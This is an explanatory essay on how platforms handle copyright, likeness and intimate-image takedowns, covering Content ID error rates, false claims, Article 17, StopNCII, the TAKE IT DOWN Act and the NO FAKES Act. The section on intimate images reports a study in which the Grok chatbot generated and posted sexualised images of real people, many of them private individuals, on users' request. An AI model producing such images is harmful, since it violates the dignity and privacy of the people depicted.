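A simple calculation shows how many wrong claims a low dispute rate can hide. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong, that 5% of the people affected by a wrong claim dispute it, and that 65% of those win. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the first two.

If 5% of claims were wrong, and uploaders disputed 5% of those and won 65% of the disputes, then out of a million claims, 50,000 would be wrong, 2,500 of those would be disputed, and 1,625 would be reversed. The other 48,375 wrong claims would stand. A company that counted only reversals would put its error rate at 0.16%, about a thirtieth of the true rate.

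We can also estimate the error rate by working backwards from YouTube's actual figures. In 2025 uploaders disputed 0.51% of claims and won 67% of those disputes, so about 0.34% of claims, or 8.5 million, ended in their favour. If each of these corrected a genuine error and, as before, 65% of people who dispute a wrong claim win, the total error rate depends on what share of people who receive wrong claims dispute them.

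| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Implied share of all claims that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Half | About 1% |
| One in five | 2.6% |
| One in ten | 5.3% |
| One in twenty | 10.5% |

The published statistics are consistent with an error rate of either 1% or 10%. If many of the uploaders' wins came from valid claims that lapsed, every figure in the table would be lower. YouTube could narrow the range by having independent reviewers check a random sample of undisputed claims. It could do the same for likeness requests, which are few enough for reviewers to check a large share.

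### False claims and the weak penalty for them

Some wrong claims are deliberate. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports the case of Samantha Shokin, who recorded the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. In autumn 2026, Media Nov Records, a company founded only in 2025, had her video removed from YouTube, which gave her a copyright strike. She sent two counter-notices. YouTube refused to act on either, writing that it was unclear whether she had a valid reason to file, and told her to contact the claimant, which ignored her.

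International Business Times UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reported a day after Gault's article that the company had withdrawn the claim. TorrentFreak asked YouTube in 2021 how many counter-notices it rejects, and YouTube would not comment.

People also abuse Content ID, even though access to it is restricted. In 2021 US prosecutors charged two men with taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue by posing as the owners of other people's music, and both later pleaded guilty. In the 2026 audit, one claimant, LatinAutorPerf, made 81 of the 417 claims on the old classical recordings. One claim listed Béla Bartók as the composer of a piece by Joseph Haydn, who died more than seventy years before Bartók was born. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with false assertion of copyright.

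Abuse is much more common when anyone can file a complaint. Google found that over 6% of the videos targeted through YouTube's public web form in the second half of 2023 were subjects of abusive requests, meaning that the sender was probably lying about ownership. It said attempted abuse was ten times as common on the form as in its restricted tools.

The law does little to deter takedown notices against lawful material. Section 512(f) penalises only knowing misrepresentation, and *Lenz v. Universal* (2016) shows how hard it is to use. In 2007 Universal had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's 29-second home video of her young son dancing to a Prince song. The Ninth Circuit held that fair use is "authorized by law", so a copyright owner has to consider it before sending a notice. But an owner who considers it and sincerely believes the use is unlawful is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable.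 The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after the notice.

Courts have occasionally ruled against claimants for sending false notices. In 2004, a court held that Diebold, a voting machine maker, had knowingly misrepresented its claim when it used copyright notices to suppress embarrassing documents. Such cases are rare because the person harmed must prove both the sender's state of mind and a financial loss. Urban and colleagues recommended higher penalties, a lower standard of proof, and a rule that senders swear to the accuracy of the whole complaint, not just their authority to send it.

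A likeness complaint under YouTube's privacy guidelines is not a copyright notice, so section 512(f)'s penalty for false notices does not apply. The pending NO FAKES Act has its own penalty, but until Congress passes that bill or a similar one, YouTube can punish a dishonest complainant only under its own rules.

### What the EU allows software to block

European law addresses over-removal more directly. Article 17 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market makes large video and music platforms liable for unlicensed uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to get permission, to keep out works that owners have identified, and to stop removed works from returning. In practice, a platform with many uploads needs matching software to meet these duties. But the same article prohibits enforcement that blocks lawful uploads, and it protects quotation, criticism, review,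 caricature, parody and pastiche. Platforms must also give users a quick way to complain, and a human must review the decision.

Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the filtering duties in Article 17, arguing that they would lead to censorship. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised the Court, accepted that the danger was real and warned that platforms may block material "where there is the slightest doubt as to its lawfulness" (quoted in Fiala and Husovec). The Court upheld Article 17 in April 2022, in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), but only because of its safeguards. It held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that platforms cannot be required to block uploads in advance if they would have to assess the content themselves to know that it was unlawful.

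In effect, this limits mandatory automatic blocking to obvious cases, such as an unaltered copy of a film that its owner has registered. A clip used in a review has to stay up until someone has checked it.

Article 17 covers copyright, not likeness claims, but the Court based these limits on freedom of expression, which applies to both. Filters could block very few replicas under the Court's test. Software can recognise an identical copy of a fake that a court has already ruled unlawful. But somebody has to judge whether a new video is synthetic, authorised or satirical, and the Court would not leave that kind of assessment to a filter.

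### Why likeness claims could go wrong more often

Only 7,626 selected organisations had access to Content ID in 2025, and 4,454 used it. Any adult with a YouTube channel can now use likeness detection, so its claimants are more like the people who fill in the public web form or complain to Google's image search. YouTube's identity check should stop one common kind of abuse, because a stranger can't easily claim someone else's face as their own. It will not stop people from complaining about genuine but embarrassing footage, much as Ella Miller used copyright forms for complaints unrelated to copyright.

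Authorisation is also harder to check for likenesses than for copyright. The 2026 audit found many wrong claims in a system where owners declare who holds each right in each country. No such records exist for likenesses, so even a very accurate face matcher would not prevent these errors. Rijo points out that likeness claims can also reach private and unlisted videos. If an actor forgets what their agent has agreed to, YouTube could block an advertisement while the client is still reviewing the draft.

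Parody and news probably make up a larger share of disputed replicas than of copied songs. Among the image search complaints that did not come from Miller, about one in nine raised a fair use question. The share could well be higher when the complainants include politicians, whom satirists have good reason to imitate. Resemblance is also less useful as evidence in likeness claims, because a parody of a senator has to look or sound like her, while a parody song can change the tune and the words.

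Finally, a wrong likeness claim does more damage to the uploader than a wrong copyright claim. Owners monetise more than 90% of Content ID claims, so if wrong claims follow the same pattern, fewer than 10% of them remove a video. Every wrong likeness claim that YouTube upholds blocks one. At the same error rate, likeness claims would take down at least ten times as many lawful videos per claim.

Other differences give good reasons to expect that YouTube's present likeness system, with its few removals, makes fewer mistakes than the public web form. YouTube staff review a likeness request before blocking anything, whereas Content ID usually acts without human involvement. A likeness claim brings no strike, so the fear that EFF describes should be weaker, although uploaders may not know that. People are also more likely to object when their video is removed than when an advertisement is added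 to it, so fewer errors should stay hidden. These reasons would no longer hold if the number of claims outgrew the reviewers, as happened in copyright, where Urban and colleagues found that companies receiving very large numbers of notices had largely stopped reading them.

The uploader can also be the vulnerable party. One company told Urban and colleagues about allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed copyright complaints about photographs their former wives had posted, hoping the women would respond with a counter-notice, which includes the sender's address. A likeness dispute on YouTube does not require a formal counter-notice, and any law that adds one should avoid giving the sender's address to the complainant.

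### When a higher error rate is worth accepting

Supporters of quick removal can accept this evidence and still argue that wrongly leaving material up also matters, and that delay harms a person more than it harms a copyright owner. If a song stays up for two weeks, YouTube can hold the advertising revenue and pay it to the owner later. No later payment can undo the harm to a woman whose colleagues watched a fake sexual video of her during a two-week delay. Film studios also complain that a leak cannot be undone, but their loss is mostly money.

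Let p be the probability that a complaint is valid, H the harm of leaving an unlawful replica online, and R the harm of removing a lawful video. Leaving the video up has an expected harm of p × H, and removing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × R. Removal is the better choice when p is greater than R / (R + H). The ratios below are illustrative, and people will disagree about them.

| Complaint | Harm of leaving it up : harm of wrong removal | Remove if the chance that it is valid exceeds |
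|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual video | 50 : 1 | 2% |
| Doctor's face in an apparent investment scam | 9 : 1 | 10% |
| Copied song, with the revenue held | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Apparent campaign satire in the last week before a vote | 1 : 4 | 80% |

Given the ratio for fake sexual videos, a platform should act even on complaints that are probably mistaken, because few lawful videos are at risk and wrongly removing one for a few days does limited damage. The same policy would be indefensible for campaign satire. A single error tolerance for all likeness claims would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

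A wrong removal also does more harm the longer it lasts. Restoring a lawful video within a day reduces that harm considerably, so a platform that reviews quickly can justify removing material on weaker evidence. Section 512, however, delays restoration until at least ten business days after a counter-notice.

The weak point in the argument is deciding which row a complaint belongs in. Nudity is visible in the file, so a reviewer can usually confirm within seconds that a complaint concerns a sexual image. Fraud and satire can look alike, because both may show a realistic public figure recommending something absurd. A senator who wants a satirical video removed has an incentive to call it a scam, and if YouTube accepted her label without checking, it would apply the 10% threshold to a video that needed the 80% one.

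## Removing intimate images: hash matching and the 48-hour rule

Removal on request works better for intimate images than for any other kind of replica. These are nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, shared without that person's consent. The person depicted can say whether they consented, and satirists and journalists rarely need to publish such images. People who spread them also tend to repost the same file, which hash matching can find.

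Every copy of a child sexual abuse image is unlawful, so platforms don't have to ask about consent. They block uploads that match shared databases of hashes. Images of adults are harder to judge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* that on X, which allows adult content, unlawful images sit alongside ones that people publish willingly. A leaked picture and a performer's own advertisement may look alike, so the platform needs to hear from the person depicted.

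Hash matching can't catch a newly made image, because no database holds its hash yet. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled about two million public conversations with Grok, the chatbot built into X, between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok generated an image in about 50,000 of them, and about 3% of those conversations produced a sexualised image of a real person. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. Abusers used to need one tool to make a fake nude and a separate site to post it. On X, a user could ask for one in a public reply and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

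### What X did with 50 nude images

In 2024 Li and colleagues tested how X responded to two kinds of complaint about the same pictures. They generated five nude pictures of invented women, and used face recognition software and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts. They then complained from five other accounts, each posing as one of the women. They reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. Apart from legal wording that the copyright form required, the messages were nearly the same.

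X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours. The fastest removal took about 13 hours and the average was about 20. X removed none of the 25 posts in the other group in three weeks and never replied to those reports. It temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group, but the five in the other group faced no consequences, although the stated penalty under X's nudity policy was immediate and permanent suspension.

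A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test was small. X removed each woman's pictures within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five separate decisions. The pictures all showed young white women, and the posts averaged about eight views each. X might have acted differently on an image that thousands of people had seen. The nudity form also required an official ID, and the lack of one for an invented woman could have counted against those reports, though X did not reject any of them.

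The copyright notices in the audit were almost certainly invalid, because US law gives no copyright in a picture that a machine generated without human authorship, and the supposed owners did not exist. X had asked for more information in an earlier trial when a notice was too short, so it seems to have checked that notices were complete but not that they were true. The audit supports the view that legal pressure gets images removed, but it also adds to the evidence that platforms act on invalid copyright notices.

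Qiwei Li, who led the audit, told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." X has since come under legal pressure over intimate images too. When platform duties under the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect in May 2026, X began directing users to new reporting tools, according to Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced*. The audit's 2024 results predate those tools, so the researchers would need to repeat the test to find out how quickly X handles reports made through them.

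### Why victims send copyright notices

Until that month, a copyright notice was often the only complaint about an intimate image of an adult that exposed an American platform to legal risk. Section 230 does not block copyright claims, and many victims can make one because they took the picture themselves. The photographer normally owns the copyright, and still owns it after sending the picture to a partner who posts it.

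If the abuser took the picture, he owns the copyright, so the victim can't send a valid takedown notice. Someone who was filmed secretly has the same problem. If the abuser used AI to edit the victim's selfie, the fake may contain enough of the original photograph to support her claim. If he started from a picture that a friend took, the friend would have to complain. A wholly AI-generated image may have no copyright owner.

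A copyright notice also exposes the sender, because it includes her name and address and platforms usually pass it to the person who posted the image. In the audit, X emailed the full copyright report to the poster. A victim may be hiding from that person. She can pay a service to file for her, but many victims can't afford one.

Copyright notices don't work as well elsewhere as they did on X. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed 70,502 web addresses listed in 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images. Websites had removed only 4% of them within 48 hours, and more than half were still accessible after 60 days. Google took a median of 11.7 days to drop an address from its search results. Most of the notices came from commercial performers protecting content they sell. In the other notices, victims most often reported small websites. Many sites operate outside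 the United States and can ignore an American notice without much risk.

Each notice also covers only the posts it identifies. In the audit's tests, reporting one copy did not lead X to remove another, even one posted by the same account. A victim who relies on copyright has to find and report every repost herself.

### Sharing a hash instead of the picture

StopNCII deals with reposts by giving many platforms the same hash. The Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service for victims, launched it with Meta in December 2021. A person who wants to use it goes through these steps:

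1. They confirm that they are an adult and appear in the image, then select the file on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on the device computes a hash. The picture itself never leaves the device.
3. StopNCII shares the hash with participating platforms and gives the person a case number, which they can use to follow or withdraw the case.
4. Each platform looks for matching images. If it finds one, it checks whether the image breaks its own rules before removing it.

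The platform's check in the last step matters because StopNCII never receives the picture. Someone could submit the hash of an embarrassing but lawful photograph, and a platform that removed every match automatically would help them suppress it.

Participants in StopNCII include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and Bumble. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had used StopNCII's hashes to act on 268,899 images in Bing by the end of August. Google said a year later that it would start using the hashes in its search engine.

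The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, runs a similar service for people who were under 18 when the picture was taken. The service, called Take It Down, opened in February 2023 and is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Users also create the hash on their own device, and don't have to give a name. Participating companies then look for matches on public or unencrypted parts of their services.

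Both services can act before anyone has posted the image, while copyright notices and removal requests help only after publication. This makes the services especially useful against sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish intimate pictures.

However, the person needs a copy of the file, so someone who has only heard that a fake exists has nothing to hash. Li and colleagues consider hashing a partial solution because edited copies can get past it. Tightly cropping or mirroring a picture usually produces a very different perceptual hash, so the person has to submit the edited version as well. Sites that don't participate never receive the hash, and companies cannot search the contents of end-to-end encrypted messages on their servers.

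### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, applies whether or not a platform has joined a hashing scheme. It made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. This requirement covers most websites and apps that mainly host material from users, including social media, messaging, and image and video sharing, as well as sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Email and internet access providers are exempt.

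The person depicted, or somebody they authorise, sends a written request containing:

- a signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the publication was non-consensual, with any relevant details;
- contact details.

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these rules and warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). A victim can complain to the agency, but the Act gives them no right to sue the platform.

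The procedure resembles a copyright notice but gives the person who posted the material much less protection.

| | Copyright notice (section 512) | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The copyright owner or an agent | The person depicted or someone they authorise |
| What the sender swears to | Authority to act for the owner, under penalty of perjury | Nothing under penalty of perjury |
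| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Other copies | Only material that the notice identifies | Reasonable efforts against known identical copies |
| Uploader's objection | Counter-notice, which can force the complainant to sue | None |
| Platform's protection for a mistaken removal | Only if it tells the uploader and honours a counter-notice | Good faith, where unlawful publication is apparent from the facts or circumstances |
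| Consequence of a knowingly false complaint | Damages and legal fees | None in the Act |

The Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts only against identical copies that already exist and that they know about, so it does not impose a full staydown duty. It also does not define "identical". A platform that uses exact hashes will miss a recompressed copy, while one that uses PDQ will probably find it. The FTC encourages platforms to go beyond the minimum. Its guidance says that they should keep tools that help prevent re-uploading, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), and National Law Review reports that it recommends hashing.

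The other is the definition of an intimate image, which the Act takes from a 2022 federal law. The image must show sexual conduct, certain sexual fluids or exposed intimate body parts. An AI-made image must also look authentic to a reasonable person. A fake that puts a colleague in a transparent dress or a bikini may humiliate her without meeting this definition. In the Grok study, 54% of the conversations that produced sexualised images involved a change into a sexualised outfit, 42% involved removing clothing or increasing nudity, and some involved both. Many of these images could therefore fall outside the Act, and X could decide under its own rules whether to remove them.

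### Enforcement from May to December 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent letters to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, reminding them of their duties (FTC, 2026). The agency also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore a removal request or offer no way to make one.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports a check of 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. The check found some way to report AI-made intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store, but the quality varied. Bluesky did not appear to accept reports from people without an account, although the FTC's guidance says non-users should also be able to submit requests easily. Some forms did not mention deepfakes. Victims searching for a form may see advertisements for paid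 services first.

On 20 May the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The companies appeared to have no process for people to request removal of images. The FTC told them to contact the agency within 48 hours about a plan to comply.

The best-known results since then have come from criminal law. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September a court imposed the first sentence under the Act, sending James Strahler to prison for 15 years (Cole, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act's maximum for publishing an image is two years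 if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child, so other charges or multiple counts must account for most of his sentence.

The FTC has apparently not announced a case against a platform for missing the 48-hour deadline. In September, it published advice titled *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October, it sued a business that it accuses of selling sham help to sextortion victims, and a federal court temporarily halted the business's activities (FTC, 2026). This fraud case does not test the removal rules, but it shows how people can exploit victims who are desperate to get images removed.

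Six months without a public case is weak evidence either way. The agency may be investigating privately, platforms may mostly be complying, or enforcement may be slow. The audit gives some reason for optimism about large platforms, because X responded to copyright notices within about a day when ignoring them carried legal risk.

Criminal penalties alone may not reduce the supply of new images much. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Fontana et al., 2026) found that a new US law did not suppress activity on three forums where people make such images. The study appeared in February, so it could not measure any effect of the platform duties.

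### The dispute over false requests

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is particularly worried about takedown requests targeting trans people, sex workers and political speech that the Trump administration dislikes. Trump told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn also expects enforcement to be politically uneven, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

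The criticism comes from victims' advocates as well as free-speech groups. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of image-based abuse, had campaigned for years for a federal criminal ban. It welcomed that part of the Act in April 2025, but warned that the removal provision was easy to misuse and would probably be counterproductive for victims.

Supporters put more weight on the harm that delay causes. Online posts tend to get most of their attention within about 30 hours, according to research that Li and colleagues cite, so even a 48-hour limit may be too late to prevent much of the damage. Images that stay online can also keep harming the person for years. Pfefferkorn accepts this point. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* she writes that victims fear anyone who looks them up will find the images, which could affect their education, careers and relationships. Removal may ease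 that fear.

The lack of a counter-notice process also helps victims. Under copyright, if an abuser files a counter-notice, the victim may have to sue him to keep the picture down. Few victims could afford to sue, and the court case might draw more attention to the image.

The harm from over-removal depends largely on what people falsely report. If someone reports a campaign speech, a reviewer can see that the video shows nobody naked and refuse the request. The Act protects a platform that removes material by mistake only if the facts make unlawful publication apparent, although a cautious or automated platform may not look closely. Lawful adult content is more vulnerable because it looks just like the material the Act covers. A stalker or business rival could pose as a performer and report her videos, and she might lose income while she persuades the platform that she published them.

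A platform can reduce this risk without delaying removals by verifying the sender's identity after it removes the image, telling the uploader, and quickly restoring the image if the sender turns out to be an impostor. The Act allows this but gives platforms little incentive to do it, because they can be penalized for wrongly restoring an image and are unlikely to be penalized for wrongly removing one. Congress could improve these incentives by adding a penalty for knowingly false requests and a quick appeal that keeps the complainant's contact details private.

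No public figures show how common false requests have been since May. The Act does not require platforms to report how many requests they receive, refuse or later find to be false, and Pfefferkorn has asked them to add these numbers to their transparency reports. The numbers would also help the Act's supporters, who cannot currently show that platforms meet the deadline. The Grok study offers more limited evidence. Fontana and colleagues used an AI model that flagged 2,643 conversations in which Grok seemed to have produced a non-consensual sexual image, but they counted about 1,500 after combining its results with human annotation. The model judged whole conversations and looked for a broader category than the Act's, but the gap is still a reason not to let software alone decide disputed cases.

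### One report, ten reposts and five new images

Suppose a student finds a fake nude of herself on a social media platform and sends a valid removal request. Before the platform acts, people repost the image ten times, with six ordinary copies and two cropped or mirrored copies on the same platform and two copies on another site. Someone then uses the same source photograph to generate five new fakes and posts them on the first platform.

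| Images | Does her first request cover them? | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The fake she reported | Yes, within 48 hours | Nothing |
| Six ordinary reposts | Probably, if the platform looks for matching hashes | Check that they have gone |
| Two cropped or mirrored reposts | Probably not | Find and report them |
| Two reposts on another site | No | Report them there, or use StopNCII if the site participates |
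| Five new fakes | No | Find and report them |

Her first request probably removes seven of the 16 images. If she submits the original to StopNCII and the other site participates, that may remove two more. She still has to find the other seven herself. If she does nothing about the new fakes, the platform has no hash it can use to find them or their reposts.

Hashing saves her the most work when many people repost the same image. If each of the five new fakes attracted ten ordinary reposts, five more reports could lead the platform to remove 55 images. But the abuser can make another fake with a single prompt. She then has to find it, look at it and report it, and other people may see it for up to two days after her report. In Hindi's article, Li says the Act leaves survivors with the burden of searching, documenting and reporting. The Berkman Klein Center's *Mapping the Burden* likewise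 calls reporting systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

Face matching could reduce this work. With the student's consent, the platform could create a template of her face and compare it only with uploads its software has classified as nude or sexual. That might catch the five new fakes and the edited copies, with far fewer comparisons than searching every upload. But it would also scan the faces of adults who chose to post such images, many of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous. A match with one of them could expose a stranger's private life to the student, so the platform's reviewers would have to check every match before showing it to her.

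## The NO FAKES Act: copyright's takedown procedure applied to AI replicas

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, so it does not help a doctor whose AI double sells fake cures or a singer whose cloned voice is used in someone else's song. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would cover both. It would create a federal right in realistic AI copies of a person's voice and appearance, and it would press platforms to remove unauthorised copies through a complaint procedure modelled on section 512. Most of its differences from section 512 favour the complainant, though it would also punish false complaints more heavily.

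### Four versions in three years

Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn and two colleagues circulated a first draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023, six months after "Heart on My Sleeve" and during an actors' strike partly over digital doubles. In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal replica law in the first part of its report on copyright and AI. It said the law should protect everyone, let people license the right but not sell it, and shield platforms from liability if they remove replicas after a complaint. For satire, news and other protected speech, it favored having courts weigh a set of factors rather than apply a fixed list of exemptions.

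Bills followed in 2024 and 2025 but did not pass, and the sponsors introduced a revised one on 20 May 2026, according to Manatt. The earlier bills gave uploaders very little protection. TechFreedom's *Letter Re NO FAKES Act* (2024) objected that the 2024 bill did not require a platform to restore a video even if it later concluded that the video was lawful. The 2025 bill still had no counter-notice, so an uploader would have had to go to court within 14 days of learning of the wrongful removal, according to Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025). The 2026 bill has a weak counter-notice.

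The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June, as Donaldson (2026) reported for the law firm Holland & Knight. Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt nevertheless raised concerns about free speech, according to a CQ Roll Call article on ArcaMax. The committee also rewrote parts of the bill. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), printed on 24 June, gives the struck text first and the committee's replacement after it.

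### A right that people can license but not sell

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. The definition covers performances the person never gave and real performances whose fundamental character has been materially altered. It doesn't cover human impressionists, and it wouldn't cover the robot in a wig from *White v. Samsung*.

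Everyone would have the right, famous or not. It is a property right, but nobody can sell it while the person is alive. The committee added that creditors and courts cannot take it either, which would rule out the kind of transfer that Ron Goldman's father sought in 2006. A person can license the right, even exclusively, on three conditions:

- the licence lasts no more than ten years, or five for a child, whose licence also needs a court's approval and ends at 18;
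- it is in writing and describes the intended uses with reasonable precision;
- an adult signs it personally (the May text let a representative sign, and the committee took that out).

Collective agreements that deal with replicas, like the one that ended the 2023 strike, can set other terms.

This is close to an arrangement in which the person keeps the right and grants specific licences. But Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, quotes a letter from civil-liberties groups warning that a background actor who signs a release, or someone who "clicks through a platform's terms of service", could hand over their face and voice for years. The warning is partly right, because American law generally treats a click as a signature, and the bill doesn't require the person to have a lawyer or a union, whereas California's contract rule in effect does. A vague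 clause in a platform's terms would probably fail the test of reasonable precision, but a carefully drafted one might pass.

When a person dies, the right passes to their heirs for ten years, whether or not the person's identity ever had commercial value. The heirs can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they can show recent authorised public use. The committee added a provision, similar to one in Tennessee's law, that counts keeping a recognisable recording or film on sale as use. The right also covers people who are already dead. If the bill passed now, Elvis Presley's heirs could register within 90 days of the law taking effect and keep control of replicas of him until 2047.

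The bill would let record labels sue directly over replicas of musicians. A company could sue if it has an exclusive recording contract with the musician or an exclusive licence to distribute even one of the musician's recordings. Read literally, that could include a label the musician left years ago. A label could not sue over a replica the musician has authorised, but it could sue over an unauthorised replica made by a fan, even if the musician does not object to it. Film studios would get no such power over replicas of actors.

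Making a replica in private would stay lawful. Liability would come from making a replica available to the public, or from distributing a tool designed mainly to imitate specific people without permission. An individual would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided knowing. A platform would be liable only after it received a proper complaint or a court order, or if it deliberately avoided receiving one. The person depicted could claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or the sums in this table if those are higher.

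| Defendant | Damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that has made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that has not | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other company | $25,000 per work |

If each viewing counts as a display, a platform in the third row would reach the limit after 150 views.

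Under section 230, the bill is also to be treated as a law "pertaining to intellectual property", which settles the disagreement between *CCBill* and *Hepp* and lets people sue platforms nationwide. It overrides some state replica laws, but not those that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's, or those on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

### The procedure beside section 512

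| | Section 512 | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the notice | Signature, the work, the material, a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised | Signature, the person imitated, the material, a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies |
| What the sender swears to under penalty of perjury | Authority to act for the owner | Authority to act for the right holder, but only if the sender is an agent |
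| Speed of removal | "Expeditiously" | "As soon as is technologically and practically feasible" |
| Staydown | None | Later uploads that match the removed item's fingerprint |
| Counter-notice | Ordinary or electronic signature, contact details, perjury penalty, consent to a court's jurisdiction | The same contents plus a stated ground, with a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary |
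| Restoration | 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues | Optional, and no sooner than 14 days, unless the complainant sues |
| Penalty for a knowingly false notice | Damages and legal fees | $25,000, or damages and legal fees if higher |

A complainant can sign electronically from a phone, while the uploader has to sign on paper in front of a notary, and do so again for the next video. Notaries usually charge little, so the obstacle is mostly the effort, but people who post a joke will rarely make it. The counter-notice also has to include the uploader's address and telephone number, and the platform has to send a copy to the complainant if it wants to restore the video. The abusive ex-husbands who used copyright complaints to obtain an address could use this procedure in the same way.

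An uploader who does all this may still not get the material restored. The restoration rule applies to a provider that receives a valid counter-notice and "opts to replace the removed material". Section 512 doesn't force platforms to restore material either, but a platform that ignores a counter-notice loses its protection against claims by the uploader. The NO FAKES Act sets no consequence for refusing. It also sets a minimum wait of 14 days but no maximum, so a platform could restore a video after three months and keep its safe harbour.

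The bill's penalty for false notices is better than copyright's, which applies only if the sender knows the claim is false. Under the bill, a sender who fails to consider in good faith whether the replica is authorised, or is satire or news, is treated as having knowingly lied. The uploader or the platform can then collect $25,000 without proving a loss.

But the bill still protects a sender who considers the matter and sincerely reaches an absurd conclusion. A coalition letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) criticised the previous year's bill because notices did not have to be objectively reasonable, and the current bill does not require this either. The $25,000 also applies to false counter-notices, a risk that a film studio can bear more easily than a student who makes parodies.

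A complainant can also find out who posted a replica. They file a copy of the notice with any federal district court, with a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that they want the uploader's identity only to protect their rights under the Act. If the papers are in order, the court clerk must issue the subpoena, and the platform must disclose any identifying information it has. No judge decides whether the replica is unlawful. Copyright owners have had the same power since 1998, and Techdirt's *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed* reports that some have used it to silence critics.

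This power to identify the makers of fake videos would help many victims, who cannot sue until they know who made the video. An official could use it just as easily to identify an anonymous satirist. If a judge looked briefly at the video before signing the subpoena, that would protect the satirist without delaying victims much.

The bill requires some services, including cloud storage, web hosts and online shops, to close the accounts of repeat violators. Unlike section 512, it doesn't extend this rule to sites that mainly host users' uploads, such as YouTube, where it would matter most. The seller who posts a new fake of the same fitness instructor every week could therefore keep his account, unless the platform's own rules say otherwise.

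### What a fingerprint can and cannot find

Unlike section 512, the NO FAKES Act covers some re-uploads. After a site that mainly hosts uploads processes a valid complaint, it must also remove later uploads that match the reported item's digital fingerprint. Music services have a similar duty for recordings that users upload. Search engines, shops and cloud services need only remove the reported item or the link to it.

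The NO FAKES Act requires a fingerprint to be so specific to "a specific piece of material" that confusion with anything else is practically impossible. A SHA-256 hash meets that standard, but a face template cannot because it matches every picture of the person. The platform chooses the method, so it can fulfill its duty by using exact hashes, even though a re-saved copy will not match.

Suppose six copies of the slimming-pill fake are online when the fitness instructor complains about one of them.

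| Video | Does her complaint cover it? |
|---|---|
| The copy she reported | Yes |
| The other five copies already online | No, she must report each one |
| The same file, uploaded again next week | Yes |
| A re-saved or cropped copy, uploaded next week | Depends on the platform's method |
| A new fake with the same script and a different background | No |

The NO FAKES Act's fingerprint duty covers only items "uploaded after" the platform has processed the notice, so it misses other copies already online. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers known copies already online but not future ones. A law with both duties would save victims a good deal of work.

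New fakes are the larger problem, as they are with intimate images. Labels and talent agencies have staff to find and report them all, but most people don't.

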